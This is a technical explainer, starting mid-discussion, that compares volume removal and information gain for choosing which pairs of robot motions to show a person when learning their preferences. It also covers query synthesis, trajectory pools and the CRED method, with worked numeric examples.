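If people never made mistakes, P would be 0 or 1 for every ω and the noise term would be zero. The answer to an evenly split question would then eliminate half the belief, and volume removal would be a sound rule. It becomes a better rule as people's answers become more reliable.

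The published proof of the theorem blurs the same distinction by writing the score as 1 − E[Σ P(q | Q, ω)²], which squares the probabilities before averaging them over ω. The formula Bıyık and colleagues give for computing the score from samples averages the probabilities before squaring them, and so does the 2020 definition once the integral is worked out. Squaring first gives only the noise term, which is 0.5 for A and 0.095 for both B and C.

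The theorem holds whether the squaring comes before or after the averaging. For each ω the squared probabilities add up to at least 1/K, so their average over ω does too, and identical motions reach this bound under both formulas. But A and B tie only if the squaring comes last. If it came first, A would beat B by a wide margin, and the rule would in effect choose the most confusing question available.

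Earlier descriptions of the rule have a similar ambiguity. In a 2018 post about their batch method, Bıyık and Sadigh say the robot should ask queries whose outcome it is very unsure about, given what it knows so far. They add that this amounts to maximising the conditional entropy of the answer given ω, the person's weights. *Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty, and in standard usage the entropy given ω is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew those weights, which is again noise. Their first explanation fits the objective they used, but the second, taken literally, describes query A.

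### Nearly identical motions

A robot that draws its motions at random will almost never produce two identical ones. Nearly identical pairs are a more practical concern, and they score almost as high as identical pairs.

If the two motions in query C are made more alike, so that every reward gap shrinks in proportion, the candidates still split three to one, but each predicts the answer with less certainty. Under the logistic model, the scores change as follows.

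| Size of the reward gaps | Probability of picking the better motion | Disagreement | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.304 | 0.095 | 0.399 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.147 | 0.304 | 0.451 |
| A quarter | 0.68 | 0.047 | 0.438 | 0.484 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Disagreement falls at every step, but the score rises. A robot that starts from C can raise its score by finding motions that split the candidates more evenly, which would help it learn, but also by making the two motions harder to tell apart.

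Nearly identical motions also keep their high score whatever the robot believes. The length of ψ caps the reward gap, so a ψ of length 0.04 keeps every P between 0.49 and 0.51, and the score cannot fall below 0.4998. A more informative query scores that well only if the current belief makes both answers about equally likely, which may no longer be true after the next answer.

How often this matters depends on the scale of the features. The driving query from the first section has a ψ of length 0.39. Its score is always at least 0.481, so volume removal would give it at least 96% of the maximum score even if the robot already knew the rider's weights. In their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues rescaled each feature to have a variance of 1 under random actions. With four features, two independent random motions then typically differ by a ψ of length 2.8, and a query with a ψ that long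 can score as low as 0.11. Larger features reduce the effect of noise on the answers, which makes it easier to separate good queries from bad ones using volume removal. Rescaling doesn't change the score of the trivial query, because its ψ is zero at any scale.

The scores are least useful at the start. Before any answers, the belief usually treats ω and −ω as equally likely. If a person with weights ω picks the first option with probability P, a person with weights −ω picks it with probability 1 − P, and the two average to 0.5. Every two-option query therefore has the same exact score of 0.5, which gives the robot no basis for choosing its first question. A demonstration would break the tie by making the belief lean in one direction.

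Sampling also breaks the tie, but in favour of the identical motions. Suppose the robot estimates p̄ from 100 sample weights. For a query as decisive as B, half the samples should favour each option, but a random draw is usually slightly uneven, so the estimate typically misses ½ by about 0.045. For identical motions, every sample gives exactly ½, so the estimate has no error. The average penalty for B is only about 0.004, and a robot searching a large pool will find some decisive queries that balance its samples almost perfectly, but they match the score of identical motions only by chance.

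### When the choice model changes the result

The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. The shortcut curve that Bıyık and Sadigh use for sampling, min(1, exp(I ω · ψ)), breaks that assumption, because its two values add up to 2 when the motions are equally good.

The failure disappears if the robot also uses the shortcut to score queries. Both answers to a trivial query, which compares identical motions, multiply the belief by 1 everywhere, so neither removes any volume. Zero is the lowest possible score, so trivial queries rank at the bottom.

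The three example queries show the reversal. A reward gap of 2.94 gives a person a 95% chance of picking the better motion. At that gap, the shortcut leaves candidates that agree with the answer unchanged and multiplies the others by 0.053.

| Query | Removed if the person picks the first option | Removed if they pick the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
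| C | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

B now comes first, C second and A last. The shortcut gives this sensible order because it removes volume only from candidates that contradict the answer. Under the logistic curve, by contrast, even a candidate that agrees with the answer loses some mass, and when the motions are equally good, every candidate loses half its mass.

So the theorem applies to the early experiments only if they scored queries with the logistic curve. Bıyık and Sadigh use one symbol, p(I | ω), for both curves and for the query objective, so their formula fits either curve. Sadigh and colleagues describe the weighting in their 2017 method as log-concave, which is true of both curves.

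The shared symbol is weak evidence that the shortcut entered the query scores. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) also samples with the shortcut, then reuses the symbol in a formula for information gain that is correct only for true probabilities. It is safest to apply the theorem only to volume removal with the softmax model, the version that the 2019 paper analyses. The theorem may not explain anything that happened in the 2017 driving experiments.

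Letting the person answer "About Equal" also changes the result. With three possible answers, the limit is 0.667. When the minimum perceivable difference δ is 1, the three answers are no longer equally likely for two identical motions, so the query scores 0.642. In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues say the extra answer improves volume removal because the trivial query is no longer a global optimum.

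They are right about the optimum, but the improvement is fragile. The table shows results from the same model for the earlier queries and for a new one in which half the candidates favour each motion by a moderate reward gap of 1.3.

| Query, with δ = 1 | Forecast for first | Forecast for second | Forecast for "About Equal" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, gap of 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 |
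| Identical motions | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.642 |
| B (even split, gap of 2.94) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.589 |
| C (three-to-one split, gap of 2.94) | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.498 |

Identical motions now score lower than the moderate query but higher than B, with which they previously tied. Volume removal scores a question higher when its possible answers are forecast to be equally likely, so it penalises a question so clear that hardly anyone would answer "About Equal".

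The result also depends on the value of δ. If δ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, a person facing two identical motions gives each of the three answers with probability ⅓. The score is then 0.667, and the trivial query is a global optimum again. Values of δ close to 0.69 give a score almost as high. Bıyık and colleagues used a range of 0 to 2 for their simulated users, which includes 0.69.

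### Why the rule still worked

Earlier studies had found that volume removal learned quickly, even though the question that scores highest on its objective is useless. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the way robots search for queries. The score has more than one peak as a function of the robot's actions, so a search that climbs from a random starting point may stop at a *local optimum*, a query that no small change would improve. That query may be more informative than the global optimum, so in their account the method worked because the search missed the global optimum.

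In their 2018 post, Bıyık and Sadigh also noted that the robot solves the problem only locally, but they suggested that local optima could hold back the method that generates one query at a time. A local search can stop at a good query or a bad one, so the two accounts are compatible, but local optima cannot be relied on to protect the robot.

Ties between queries may be a better explanation. With two options, every query with p̄ = ½ gets the maximum score. In a space of four feature differences, these queries typically form a three-dimensional surface, and identical motions correspond to a single point on it, ψ = 0. A search that starts from two quite different motions can climb to the nearest part of the surface and stop there, well away from ψ = 0, at a global optimum that is also informative. This would explain why volume removal often produced useful questions, and also why it sometimes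 produced very hard ones, since the score is the same everywhere on the surface.

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the robot to avoid unanswerable questions when it picks from a fixed pool. In the main 2019 simulations, the robot took the best-scoring of its 500,000 random queries, so there was no iterative search that could stop early. Any nearly identical pairs in the pool were ranked directly against the informative ones.

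They also repeated the comparison with a continuous search in the linear system, Driver and Tosser tasks. Volume removal still learned more slowly than information gain in all three, so getting stuck at local optima did not help it enough to catch up. The 2024 paper by Bıyık and colleagues abandons volume removal, citing these failure cases and the consistently better results from information gain.

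## Information gain and the person's uncertainty

Volume removal can reward a useless answer because it measures the belief before rescaling. Information gain compares the rescaled beliefs before and after the answer, so an answer that leaves every probability unchanged has zero information gain. For this comparison, the robot needs a measure of how uncertain a belief is.

### Uncertainty in bits

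An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits. A certain outcome carries none, a coin landing heads carries 1, and a one-in-twenty event carries 4.3. *Entropy*, written H, is the average surprise:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If ω has four equally likely candidates, its entropy is 2 bits, and identifying it takes two yes-or-no questions answered without error. The entropy of an event with two outcomes depends only on the probability p of one of them, so it can be written h(p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.286 bits at p = 0.95 and zero at p = 1.

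The *mutual information* between ω and the answer q is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its belief:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E_q[H(ω | q, Q)]

Here E_q averages over the possible answers, using the robot's own forecasts p̄. The information-gain rule picks the query that maximizes this number.

Query C from the previous section splits the four candidates three to one. The robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person picks the first option, which the robot expects with probability 0.725, 1.68 bits remain. If they pick the second, the belief concentrates on ω₄ and 0.79 bits remain. On average, 1.44 bits remain, so C's expected information gain is 0.56 bits.

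The less likely answer to C removes 1.21 bits, which is possible because the one-bit limit for a two-option question applies to the average over its answers. A single answer can also make the robot less certain, for example by contradicting something it was 90% sure of, but the average reduction in uncertainty is never negative.

This objective is much older than its use in robotics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied it to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. MacKay (1992) used similar measures to choose training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He noted that the choice then doesn't depend on any later test or on the consequences of a wrong decision. For a robot, a bit of information about ω therefore counts the same whether or not it would change the motion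 the robot finally carries out.

### From the weights to the answer

Information gain is awkward to compute directly from its definition. The robot represents its belief as a set of samples, and entropy estimates from samples are prone to bias. It would also need to compute a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. With 500,000 two-option candidates, that means a million updates to choose one question.

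Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by rearranging the formula. Written as an average over ω and q together, the expected drop in entropy is

I = E[log₂ P(ω | q, Q) − log₂ P(ω)]

Bayes' rule says that an answer multiplies the probability of ω by P(q | Q, ω) / p̄_q. The difference between the two logarithms is the logarithm of that factor, so

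I = E[log₂ P(q | Q, ω) − log₂ p̄_q] = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | Q, ω)]

Both entropies are now about the answer, which has only two or three possible values, and the robot needs only its current belief.

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew their weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A query scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but could predict it confidently if it knew which candidate ω was correct. This requires different candidates to lead to different predictions, which is why Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

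They also extended it to pairwise preferences, eight years before Bıyık and colleagues proposed it for comparing robot motions. Later papers use the same two terms for other problems, such as learning how a decision-maker weighs competing objectives (*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, 2023).

The derivation doesn't depend on the softmax model. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that the model only has to be Bayesian, so the formula also covers queries with more options and weak queries that allow the answer "About Equal".

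### The three queries again

| Query | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (every candidate at 0.50) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B (even split at 0.95) | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| C (three-to-one split at 0.95) | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 | 0.399 |

(Rounding accounts for the last digit in the row for C.)

The robot is equally unsure how the person will answer A and B, so the first term is the same for both and only the second term differs. A person with any of the four candidate weights would guess at A, while at B each would pick one particular option 95% of the time. Answers to B and C are equally predictable once ω is known, but B has higher information gain because it divides the candidates more evenly.

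The information gain of a query made of identical motions is always zero, the lowest possible value, for any number of options and any minimum perceivable difference δ. Every ω gives the same answer probabilities for such a query, so the two terms of information gain are equal, whatever those probabilities are. Adding "About Equal" to volume removal did not guarantee the lowest score for these queries.

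Information gain fixes the ranking because it subtracts the noise, not because it uses logarithms. Subtracting the noise term from volume removal's score would produce the same order, with B first and A last.

In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues had already described what happens without the subtraction. *Maximum Entropy Sampling* keeps only the first term. Its inventors meant it for measurements with the same noise everywhere, where the second term is constant and dropping it does no harm. In classification the noise varies, and the rule can keep choosing points near the boundary between two classes or wherever the answers are noisiest. For two-option queries, the first term and the volume-removal score both depend only on p̄ and peak at ½, so they always rank queries in the same order. Houlsby and colleagues' warning therefore also applies to volume removal with the softmax model.

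### Computing the score from samples

With M sample weights drawn from the belief, Bıyık and colleagues estimate the information gain as

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω) log₂ [ M · P(q | Q, ω) / Σ_ω′ P(q | Q, ω′) ]

The sum over ω′, divided by M, is the forecast p̄_q, so the logarithm compares the answer's probability under one sample ω with its average probability over all the samples. It is positive if ω makes the answer more likely than average and negative if less likely. The factor P(q | Q, ω) in front scales each logarithm by how often a person with weights ω would give that answer, and 1/M averages over the samples.

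For ω₁ in query B, the first option contributes 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.880 and the second contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5) = −0.166, for a total of 0.714. The other three candidates give the same total by symmetry, so the average is also 0.714. In query C, each of the three candidates that agree gives 0.247, while ω₄ gives 1.506, about two-thirds of the total. Most of C's value therefore comes from the chance of finding out that the person's preferences match ω₄.

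The estimate equals the exact information gain for a belief concentrated on the M samples. It is never negative, and it is exactly zero for identical motions, so random sampling cannot raise a trivial query's ranking the way it could under volume removal. The estimate slightly undervalues decisive queries. With 100 samples, it is about 0.006 bits too low on average for an evenly split query like B.

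Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain takes the same order of computation as volume removal. Both rules use the probability of each of the K options under each of the M samples. Volume removal adds up the probabilities for each option and squares the totals. Information gain uses the same totals, then takes one logarithm per probability. The computation for both grows in proportion to K × M, though the logarithms make each step of information gain somewhat slower.

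When the reward is a Gaussian process, the robot can skip the samples. For the probit choice model, Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of the reward gap between the two options under the belief:

I ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The reward is scaled so that the noise in the gap has variance 1. The second term approximates an integral that has no closed-form solution. Houlsby and colleagues report that this approximation is off by at most 0.27%, but the Gaussian belief is itself an approximation.

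If the robot expects no gap on average (μ = 0) and σ is 1, the query is worth 0.28 bits. Raising σ to 3 increases this to 0.67, because one motion is now probably much better than the other and the robot doesn't know which. If σ stays at 1 but the robot already expects a gap of 2, the value falls to 0.12.

### When the two rules agree

If people never made mistakes, each ω would determine the answer, so the person's uncertainty would be zero and the information gain would be h(p̄). Since h(p̄) and the volume-removal score both rise as p̄ approaches ½, the two rules would rank all two-option queries the same way, except for exact ties, because even a flawless person has to pick at random between identical motions.

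The same is true if the noise is constant. Someone who presses the wrong button one time in twenty, however obvious the answer, adds 0.286 bits of uncertainty to every query, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking. For two options, the two rules choose differently only because the choice model predicts noisier answers to some questions than to others. If the model is wrong about which questions those are, the advantage of information gain is based on the model's error.

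With three options, the two rules can rank queries differently even without noise. A query that splits the belief 50/50 and leaves the third option with no support removes 0.5 of the volume on average and gives 1 bit. A 68/16/16 split removes only 0.486 on average but gives 1.22 bits. Information gain puts more weight on the two unlikely answers, each of which would eliminate 84% of the belief.

### Motions that are nearly the same

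As two motions become more alike, their information gain score falls towards zero, whereas their volume removal score could rise. A short calculation shows how fast the information gain score falls.

When the feature difference ψ is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so a person with weights ω picks the first motion with probability of about ½ + ω · ψ/4. Near its peak, entropy follows the curve h(½ + x) ≈ 1 − 2x²/ln 2. Put x = ω · ψ/4 into both terms. The robot's uncertainty depends on the square of the average x, and the person's depends on the average of x². The difference between them is proportional to the variance of x, which gives

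I ≈ ψᵀΣψ / (8 ln 2) bits

where Σ is the covariance matrix of ω under the belief. The quantity ψᵀΣψ is the variance of the reward gap, or how widely the candidates differ on how much better one motion is than the other. Halving ψ divides it by four, so the robot learns a quarter as much.

Query C shows the two rules moving in opposite directions as the motions become more alike:

| Size of the reward gaps | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
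|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.399 | 0.562 |
| Half | 0.451 | 0.234 |
| A quarter | 0.484 | 0.069 |
| Zero | 0.500 | 0 |

When the gaps are a quarter of their original size, the approximation gives 0.073 bits, close to the true value of 0.069. At the original size it gives 1.17 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for a two-option query, so it is only a guide when the gaps are small.

The estimate is also close for the kitchen query worked by hand in the second section. Its variance is 0.30, which gives an estimate of 0.054 bits, and the exact value is 0.050. Volume removal scored this query within 1% of the maximum despite its small information gain.

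The driving query from the first section provides even less information. If the belief is uniform over the four-dimensional unit ball, the variance of each weight is 1/6. With a ψ of length 0.39, the formula gives about 0.005 bits, so a robot learning at that rate would need more than 200 questions to gain one bit. With the rescaled features from the 2019 simulations, a pair of random motions typically has a ψ of length 2.8 and provides about 0.17 bits under the same belief. The estimated information gain from any question therefore also depends on the units of the features.

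Unlike volume removal, information gain also gives the robot a basis for choosing its first question. With a uniform belief, the first term is 1 bit for every two-option query, so only the person's uncertainty varies. That uncertainty is lowest when ψ is longest, so the robot first asks the person to compare the two motions whose features differ most.

### What "easy" means

Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain favours easy questions "without any additional easiness term". In their 2020 article, they add that this preference is "not a heuristic addition". This is mathematically correct, because they defined the objective as information about ω, and a term for the person's uncertainty appeared when they rearranged it.

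But the rule favors an easy question only when the answer would be informative. If all four candidates picked the first option 95% of the time, the question would be as easy as query B but would provide no information, because the robot could already predict the answer. The rule can also prefer the harder of two questions. A question that splits the candidates evenly and that people answer correctly 92% of the time provides 0.598 bits, so it ranks above query C, which people answer correctly 95% of the time.

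A question is also "easy" here only in the sense that the choice model would predict the answer confidently if it knew the person's weights. In the softmax model, that confidence depends only on the reward gap ω · ψ. Suppose the cautious rider from the first section compares two motions that differ only in closeness to the other car, by 2 units of the rescaled features, which gives a reward gap of 1.4. In a second pair, one motion keeps much further from the other car and holds a better speed, but strays from its lane, with ψ = (−2, −1, 0, −3). The gap is again 1.4. The model predicts that the rider picks the better motion 80% of the time in both cases, even though the rider has to weigh three features against one another in the second.

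The formula also doesn't distinguish a person who can't see a difference from one who sees it and doesn't care. Someone whose favourite reaching speed is 5 m/s can easily tell 3 from 7 and may still have no preference between them. A small ψ guarantees a small reward gap for everyone, which is why information gain avoids motions that look alike. But motions that look very different can also have equal rewards.

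Information gain also leaves out the time and attention each question requires. A minute-long pair of motions gets the same score as a five-second pair with the same features. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) uses information gain because experts grow tired or impatient after a certain number of queries. Choosing more informative questions helps, but the objective doesn't account for some questions being more tiring than others.

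Bıyık and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their approach relies on a cognitive model of the person and is limited by that model's accuracy. MacKay raised a broader version of the problem in 1992, warning that all such criteria assume the space of hypotheses is correct and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

Their first remedy is to learn the choice model and fit it to each person. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, lets the designer use any parametric model and choose which of its parameters to learn. Richer answers, such as how much the person prefers one motion to the other, would need a better model than the present one.

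Scoring a query is harder when some of the model's parameters are unknown. Bıyık and colleagues average the information the robot would gain about ω if it knew those parameters. Houlsby and colleagues instead average the unknown parameters out of the answer probabilities before computing the entropies, which measures what the robot learns about ω without knowing them. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to the person having mixed up the two buttons. An otherwise perfect question then scores one bit under the first method and zero under the second. Zero is correct for that single answer, because the robot learns nothing about ω from it. The two scores are probably much closer when the unknown parameter is δ, because δ changes how often a person says "About Equal" but not which motion they like better.

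Another proposal is to subtract a penalty from the information gain. Bıyık and colleagues suggest a penalty that is smaller when one feature differs much more than any other, because such a question may be easier to interpret. This would favour the rider's first pair over the second, which the choice model alone cannot do.

They also suggest weighting the person's uncertainty:

score = H(q | Q) − λ E_ω[H(q | Q, ω)]

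At λ = 1 the score is information gain. At λ = 0 it is Maximum Entropy Sampling, with all the faults of volume removal. Larger values of λ favour easier questions. At λ = 1.5, query C scores 0.419 and overtakes the 92% question, which scores 0.397. The robot then gets slightly less information but fewer wrong answers, and the score no longer measures information. Bıyık and colleagues leave the choice of λ to further research. Changing λ can only strengthen the preference for questions the model predicts are easy, so it would not help the rider who has to weigh three features at once.

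## Generating the trajectories to compare

Volume removal and information gain only rank candidate queries, so the robot also needs a way to generate them. It can *synthesise* a query by adjusting two motions until their score stops rising, or it can simulate a large *pool* of random queries in advance and pick the best one. Sadigh and colleagues used synthesis in 2017, while the main simulations of 2019 and 2020 used pools. The choice affects how long a person waits, what the motions look like and how badly a flawed scoring rule can fail.

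### Building a query from scratch

Bıyık and Sadigh describe a query by its starting state, the actions of any other agents, and two control sequences, one for each motion. The robot maximises the score over all of these at once. The simulator computes the resulting states, so every candidate motion obeys the simulated dynamics. The remaining constraints are limits on the inputs, such as how sharply the car can steer. In the version of Driver from the first section, each control sequence has ten numbers, so the search covers 20 dimensions even if the starting state and the other car's behaviour stay fixed.

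Bıyık and Sadigh propose a *quasi-Newton* method for this search. Such a method climbs using the gradient of the score, which is its slope in every direction, and a running estimate of how the slope changes. In outline, it works like this:

1. Draw sample weights from the belief and keep them fixed during the search.
2. Pick a starting pair of control sequences, simulate both motions, and compute ψ and the score.
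3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every control input.
4. Estimate the curvature from how the gradient changed over earlier steps, and use it to set the direction and length of the next step.
5. Repeat until no small change raises the score.

The sample weights enter in the third step. Changing a control input changes the states, which changes the features and therefore ψ. The chain rule multiplies these effects together. This part of the calculation is the same for both scoring rules, which differ in how the score responds to ψ.

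Let Pᵢ be the probability that a person with sample weights ωᵢ picks the first motion, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. Under the logistic model, the gradients with respect to ψ are

- expected volume removed: 2(1 − 2p̄) × average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ωᵢ
- information gain: (1/ln 2) × average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)(ωᵢ · ψ − L)ωᵢ, where L = ln(p̄/(1 − p̄))

In the kitchen example from the second section, ψ is (2, 1) and there are four equally likely candidates. The volume-removal gradient is (−0.023, 0.037), which is almost at right angles to ψ. A small step therefore turns ψ so that it splits the candidates more evenly, but barely changes its length. The information-gain gradient is (0.035, 0.022), which points within about five degrees of ψ, so a small step lengthens ψ, which makes the motions more different.

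Both gradients are zero when the two motions are identical, so a search that starts there cannot move, even though identical motions are the worst possible query for information gain. The robot therefore has to start the search from two different motions.

The search can also stop too early elsewhere. Suppose the car in one motion passes another vehicle on the left. Small changes cannot turn this into a pass on the right without going through a collision, and the queries along the way may score lower. Some features are nearly flat over large regions. Driver's closeness feature is about 0.000006 when the cars have the same horizontal position but are 2 units apart vertically, so the gradient barely reflects the effect of bringing them together. Starting the search from several places helps, but each start adds computation.

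Information gain has the same difficulty. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *CRED* that direct searches for queries with high information gain often stop at local maxima. The 2018 worst-case version of volume removal poses a further problem for quasi-Newton methods, which work best on smooth functions. Because it takes the smaller of two amounts, its gradient jumps at p̄ = ½, where the score peaks.

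### Choosing from a pool

With a pool, the robot does most of the computation before it asks the person any questions. Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories, computed the ψ of each pair once, and reused these values in every experiment. With 1,000 sample weights, choosing a question from the whole pool requires computing 500 million reward gaps, but each gap needs only a few multiplications and no new simulation.

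This method needs no gradients, which makes it easier to use when the physics or the features change abruptly. In Tosser, one feature is the object's distance to the nearest basket, and its slope jumps when a different basket becomes the nearest. A gradient search has to handle that jump, but scanning a pool uses only the feature's value. The scan always finds the best query in the pool, though it can miss a better one outside the pool. A larger pool reduces this risk, but the computation grows in proportion to the pool's size.

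Random controls can leave large gaps in the pool of motions. For example, a person might well want to judge an ordinary motion such as a car driving straight ahead at full acceleration. In Driver, this requires five steering values near zero and five acceleration values near the maximum. If each value has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the right range, a random motion has all ten in range once in ten billion tries. A pool of 500,000 queries contains a million motions, so the chance that it includes even one like this is about 1 in 10,000. Other control sequences can produce similar features, so the gap in feature space may be smaller than these odds suggest.

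Bıyık and Sadigh avoided this problem in their linear system by making the features equal to the controls, so that random controls covered the feature space evenly. For most robots, even coverage isn't guaranteed. Random controls rarely produce the extreme motions that give a long ψ, and the lack of these motions matters most late in learning. When the belief is already narrow and an answer is still hard to predict, the information gained grows roughly with the square of the length of ψ.

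The pool can also consist of single motions instead of ready-made pairs. In the APReL software library, Bıyık and colleagues optimise over a predefined set of trajectories. About 1,000 motions can form 500,000 pairs, which saves a lot of simulation, but the person sees the same 1,000 motions in different combinations.

Both methods can produce unrealistic trajectories. Random inputs can make a car weave for no reason. An optimiser can produce a strange motion because it separates two reward functions. If the optimiser also controls the other car, it may make that car behave as no driver would. Bıyık and Sadigh kept the other agents' actions fixed to make the trajectories more realistic.

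Both methods also depend on a model of the robot and its surroundings. DeepMind (2019) describes a system that learns such a model from random trajectories or safe expert demonstrations. It then synthesises hypothetical behaviour, which the user labels with rewards before any robot carries out the task. The same approach could generate motions for a person to compare, but errors in the learned model could lead a search to choose a motion that scores well and might be impossible in reality.

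### Which method learns faster

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues found that a robot learned faster from driving queries it had synthesised than from queries that were actively chosen but not synthesised, or not actively chosen at all. The first comparison matters more here because it separates the benefit of constructing a query from the benefit of choosing one. But the size of that benefit depends on the set the robot would otherwise choose from, since a few hundred random drives are easier to improve on than 500,000. The experiments also covered only driving.

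The 2018 results are more mixed. Bıyık and Sadigh compared single queries from continuous search with batches of ten from the pool. The single queries led to the fastest learning in the linear system but did poorly in Lunar Lander and Tosser. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the search got stuck, which is plausible because updating the robot's belief after every answer should otherwise have been an advantage.

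The same study is less useful for comparing query times, because its fast and slow methods differed in two ways. The batch methods chose queries from a pool and took about 4 to 6 seconds per query, while the continuous search updated after every answer and took more than a minute. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this biases the comparison. They add that a robot choosing one query at a time from a pool would still be slow, because it has to draw new sample weights and scan the pool after every answer.

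### When a better search makes the question worse

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in early studies because the search stopped before it reached the trivial query. If so, a better optimiser should make the rule perform worse. The kitchen example shows how far this is true. A volume-removal search starting from ψ = (2, 1) turns ψ to about (1.87, 1.20), where the candidates' average forecast is ½. The score there is the maximum, 0.5, so the search stops.

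Doubling this ψ would leave the volume-removal score at 0.5 but raise the information gain from 0.05 to 0.17 bits. Shrinking ψ to zero would also leave the score at 0.5 but reduce the information gain to zero. So a stronger search raises the volume-removal score to that of the trivial query, but it can still return two quite different motions.

When the query is chosen from a pool, the scoring rule favors similar motions. Halving a short ψ roughly halves the gap between the average forecast and ½. Among random queries, one whose ψ is half as long is therefore about twice as likely to come within a given small distance of a perfect score. Enlarging the pool brings the best score closer to 0.5 but doesn't remove this bias. Bıyık and colleagues write in the APReL paper that volume removal often presents very similar trajectories.

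In the appendix of their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues replaced the pool of trajectories with continuous search. Information gain still outperformed volume removal, both when users had to pick a motion and when they could answer "About Equal". Learning was also faster with the "About Equal" option than without it. They left out the Fetch robot because searching its large action space took too much computation.

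The advantage of information gain therefore does not depend on scanning a fixed pool. But the appendix presents its results only as learning curves and compares scoring rules rather than search methods, so we cannot tell from it how much of volume removal's early success came from searches that stopped early.

### Motions that are best for someone

A robot can start from the reward weights instead of searching through control inputs. APReL includes a rule by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer for finding two likely weight vectors that differ greatly. A *planner*, a program that finds the best motion for a given reward, then produces one motion for each vector.

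Tung and colleagues build on a similar idea in CRED (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design). For a given scene, the robot samples weight vectors from its belief and keeps a smaller set that point in different directions. It plans the best motion for each vector, computes the information gain of every pair of motions, and keeps the pair with the highest. With ten motions, the robot has only 45 pairs to score, but it must first solve ten planning problems.

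If motion A is the best one for ω₁ and motion B is the best one for ω₂, then ω₁ · ψ cannot be negative and ω₂ · ψ cannot be positive, so neither motion scores higher under both candidates. Each motion also serves a purpose that some person might have, which random motions often do not.

The method fails if the scene leads every candidate to the same motion. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short or a long paved route. Everyone who dislikes long routes would choose the short one, however they feel about grass or asphalt. If only the short route were asphalt, people who dislike asphalt would take the detour, and the choice would reveal something about their surface preferences.

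So CRED also searches over scenes, using *Bayesian optimisation*, which needs no gradient with respect to the scene. It proposes a scene, finds the best pair of motions in it, and records their information gain. A Gaussian process fitted to these records predicts the information gain of untested scenes and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. CRED next tries the scene with the highest sum of the prediction and a multiple of its uncertainty, so it explores both promising and unfamiliar scenes. After a set number of rounds, the robot shows the person the best pair found.

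Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the search can change | Preferences to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Wind power, from 1 to 20 | Direction of approach and landing speed |
| Tabletop | Where objects stand on the table | Which objects to avoid passing over with a cup of coffee |
| Navigation | The surfaces along the shortest route | Which terrains to avoid, and route length |

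They simulated ten users with different preferences and measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible features. This measure differs from alignment, so the scores are not comparable with those in earlier studies. CRED reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in Tabletop and 0.906 in Navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 queries in Lunar Lander and within 10 in Tabletop.

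One baseline applied information gain to pre-generated random motions in a fixed scene. Another planned with the average of the belief and added random exploration. CRED ended with better results than both in every task, and the second baseline levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either the scene search or the sampled-weight planning from CRED slowed learning or lowered final accuracy.

Tung and colleagues also replaced the scene search with random scenes, which did worse in almost every case. In Navigation, however, random motions in random scenes were competitive with CRED. These motions did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features. A simulated user can still compare motions in which a delivery robot wanders off, because it only computes rewards, but a real person may find them hard to interpret.

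A study with 25 participants tested this. Each person answered six queries per task for each of three methods. The motions were drawn as arrows over the scene. The table gives medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random motions, random scenes | Planning with the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, Tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, Navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
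| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

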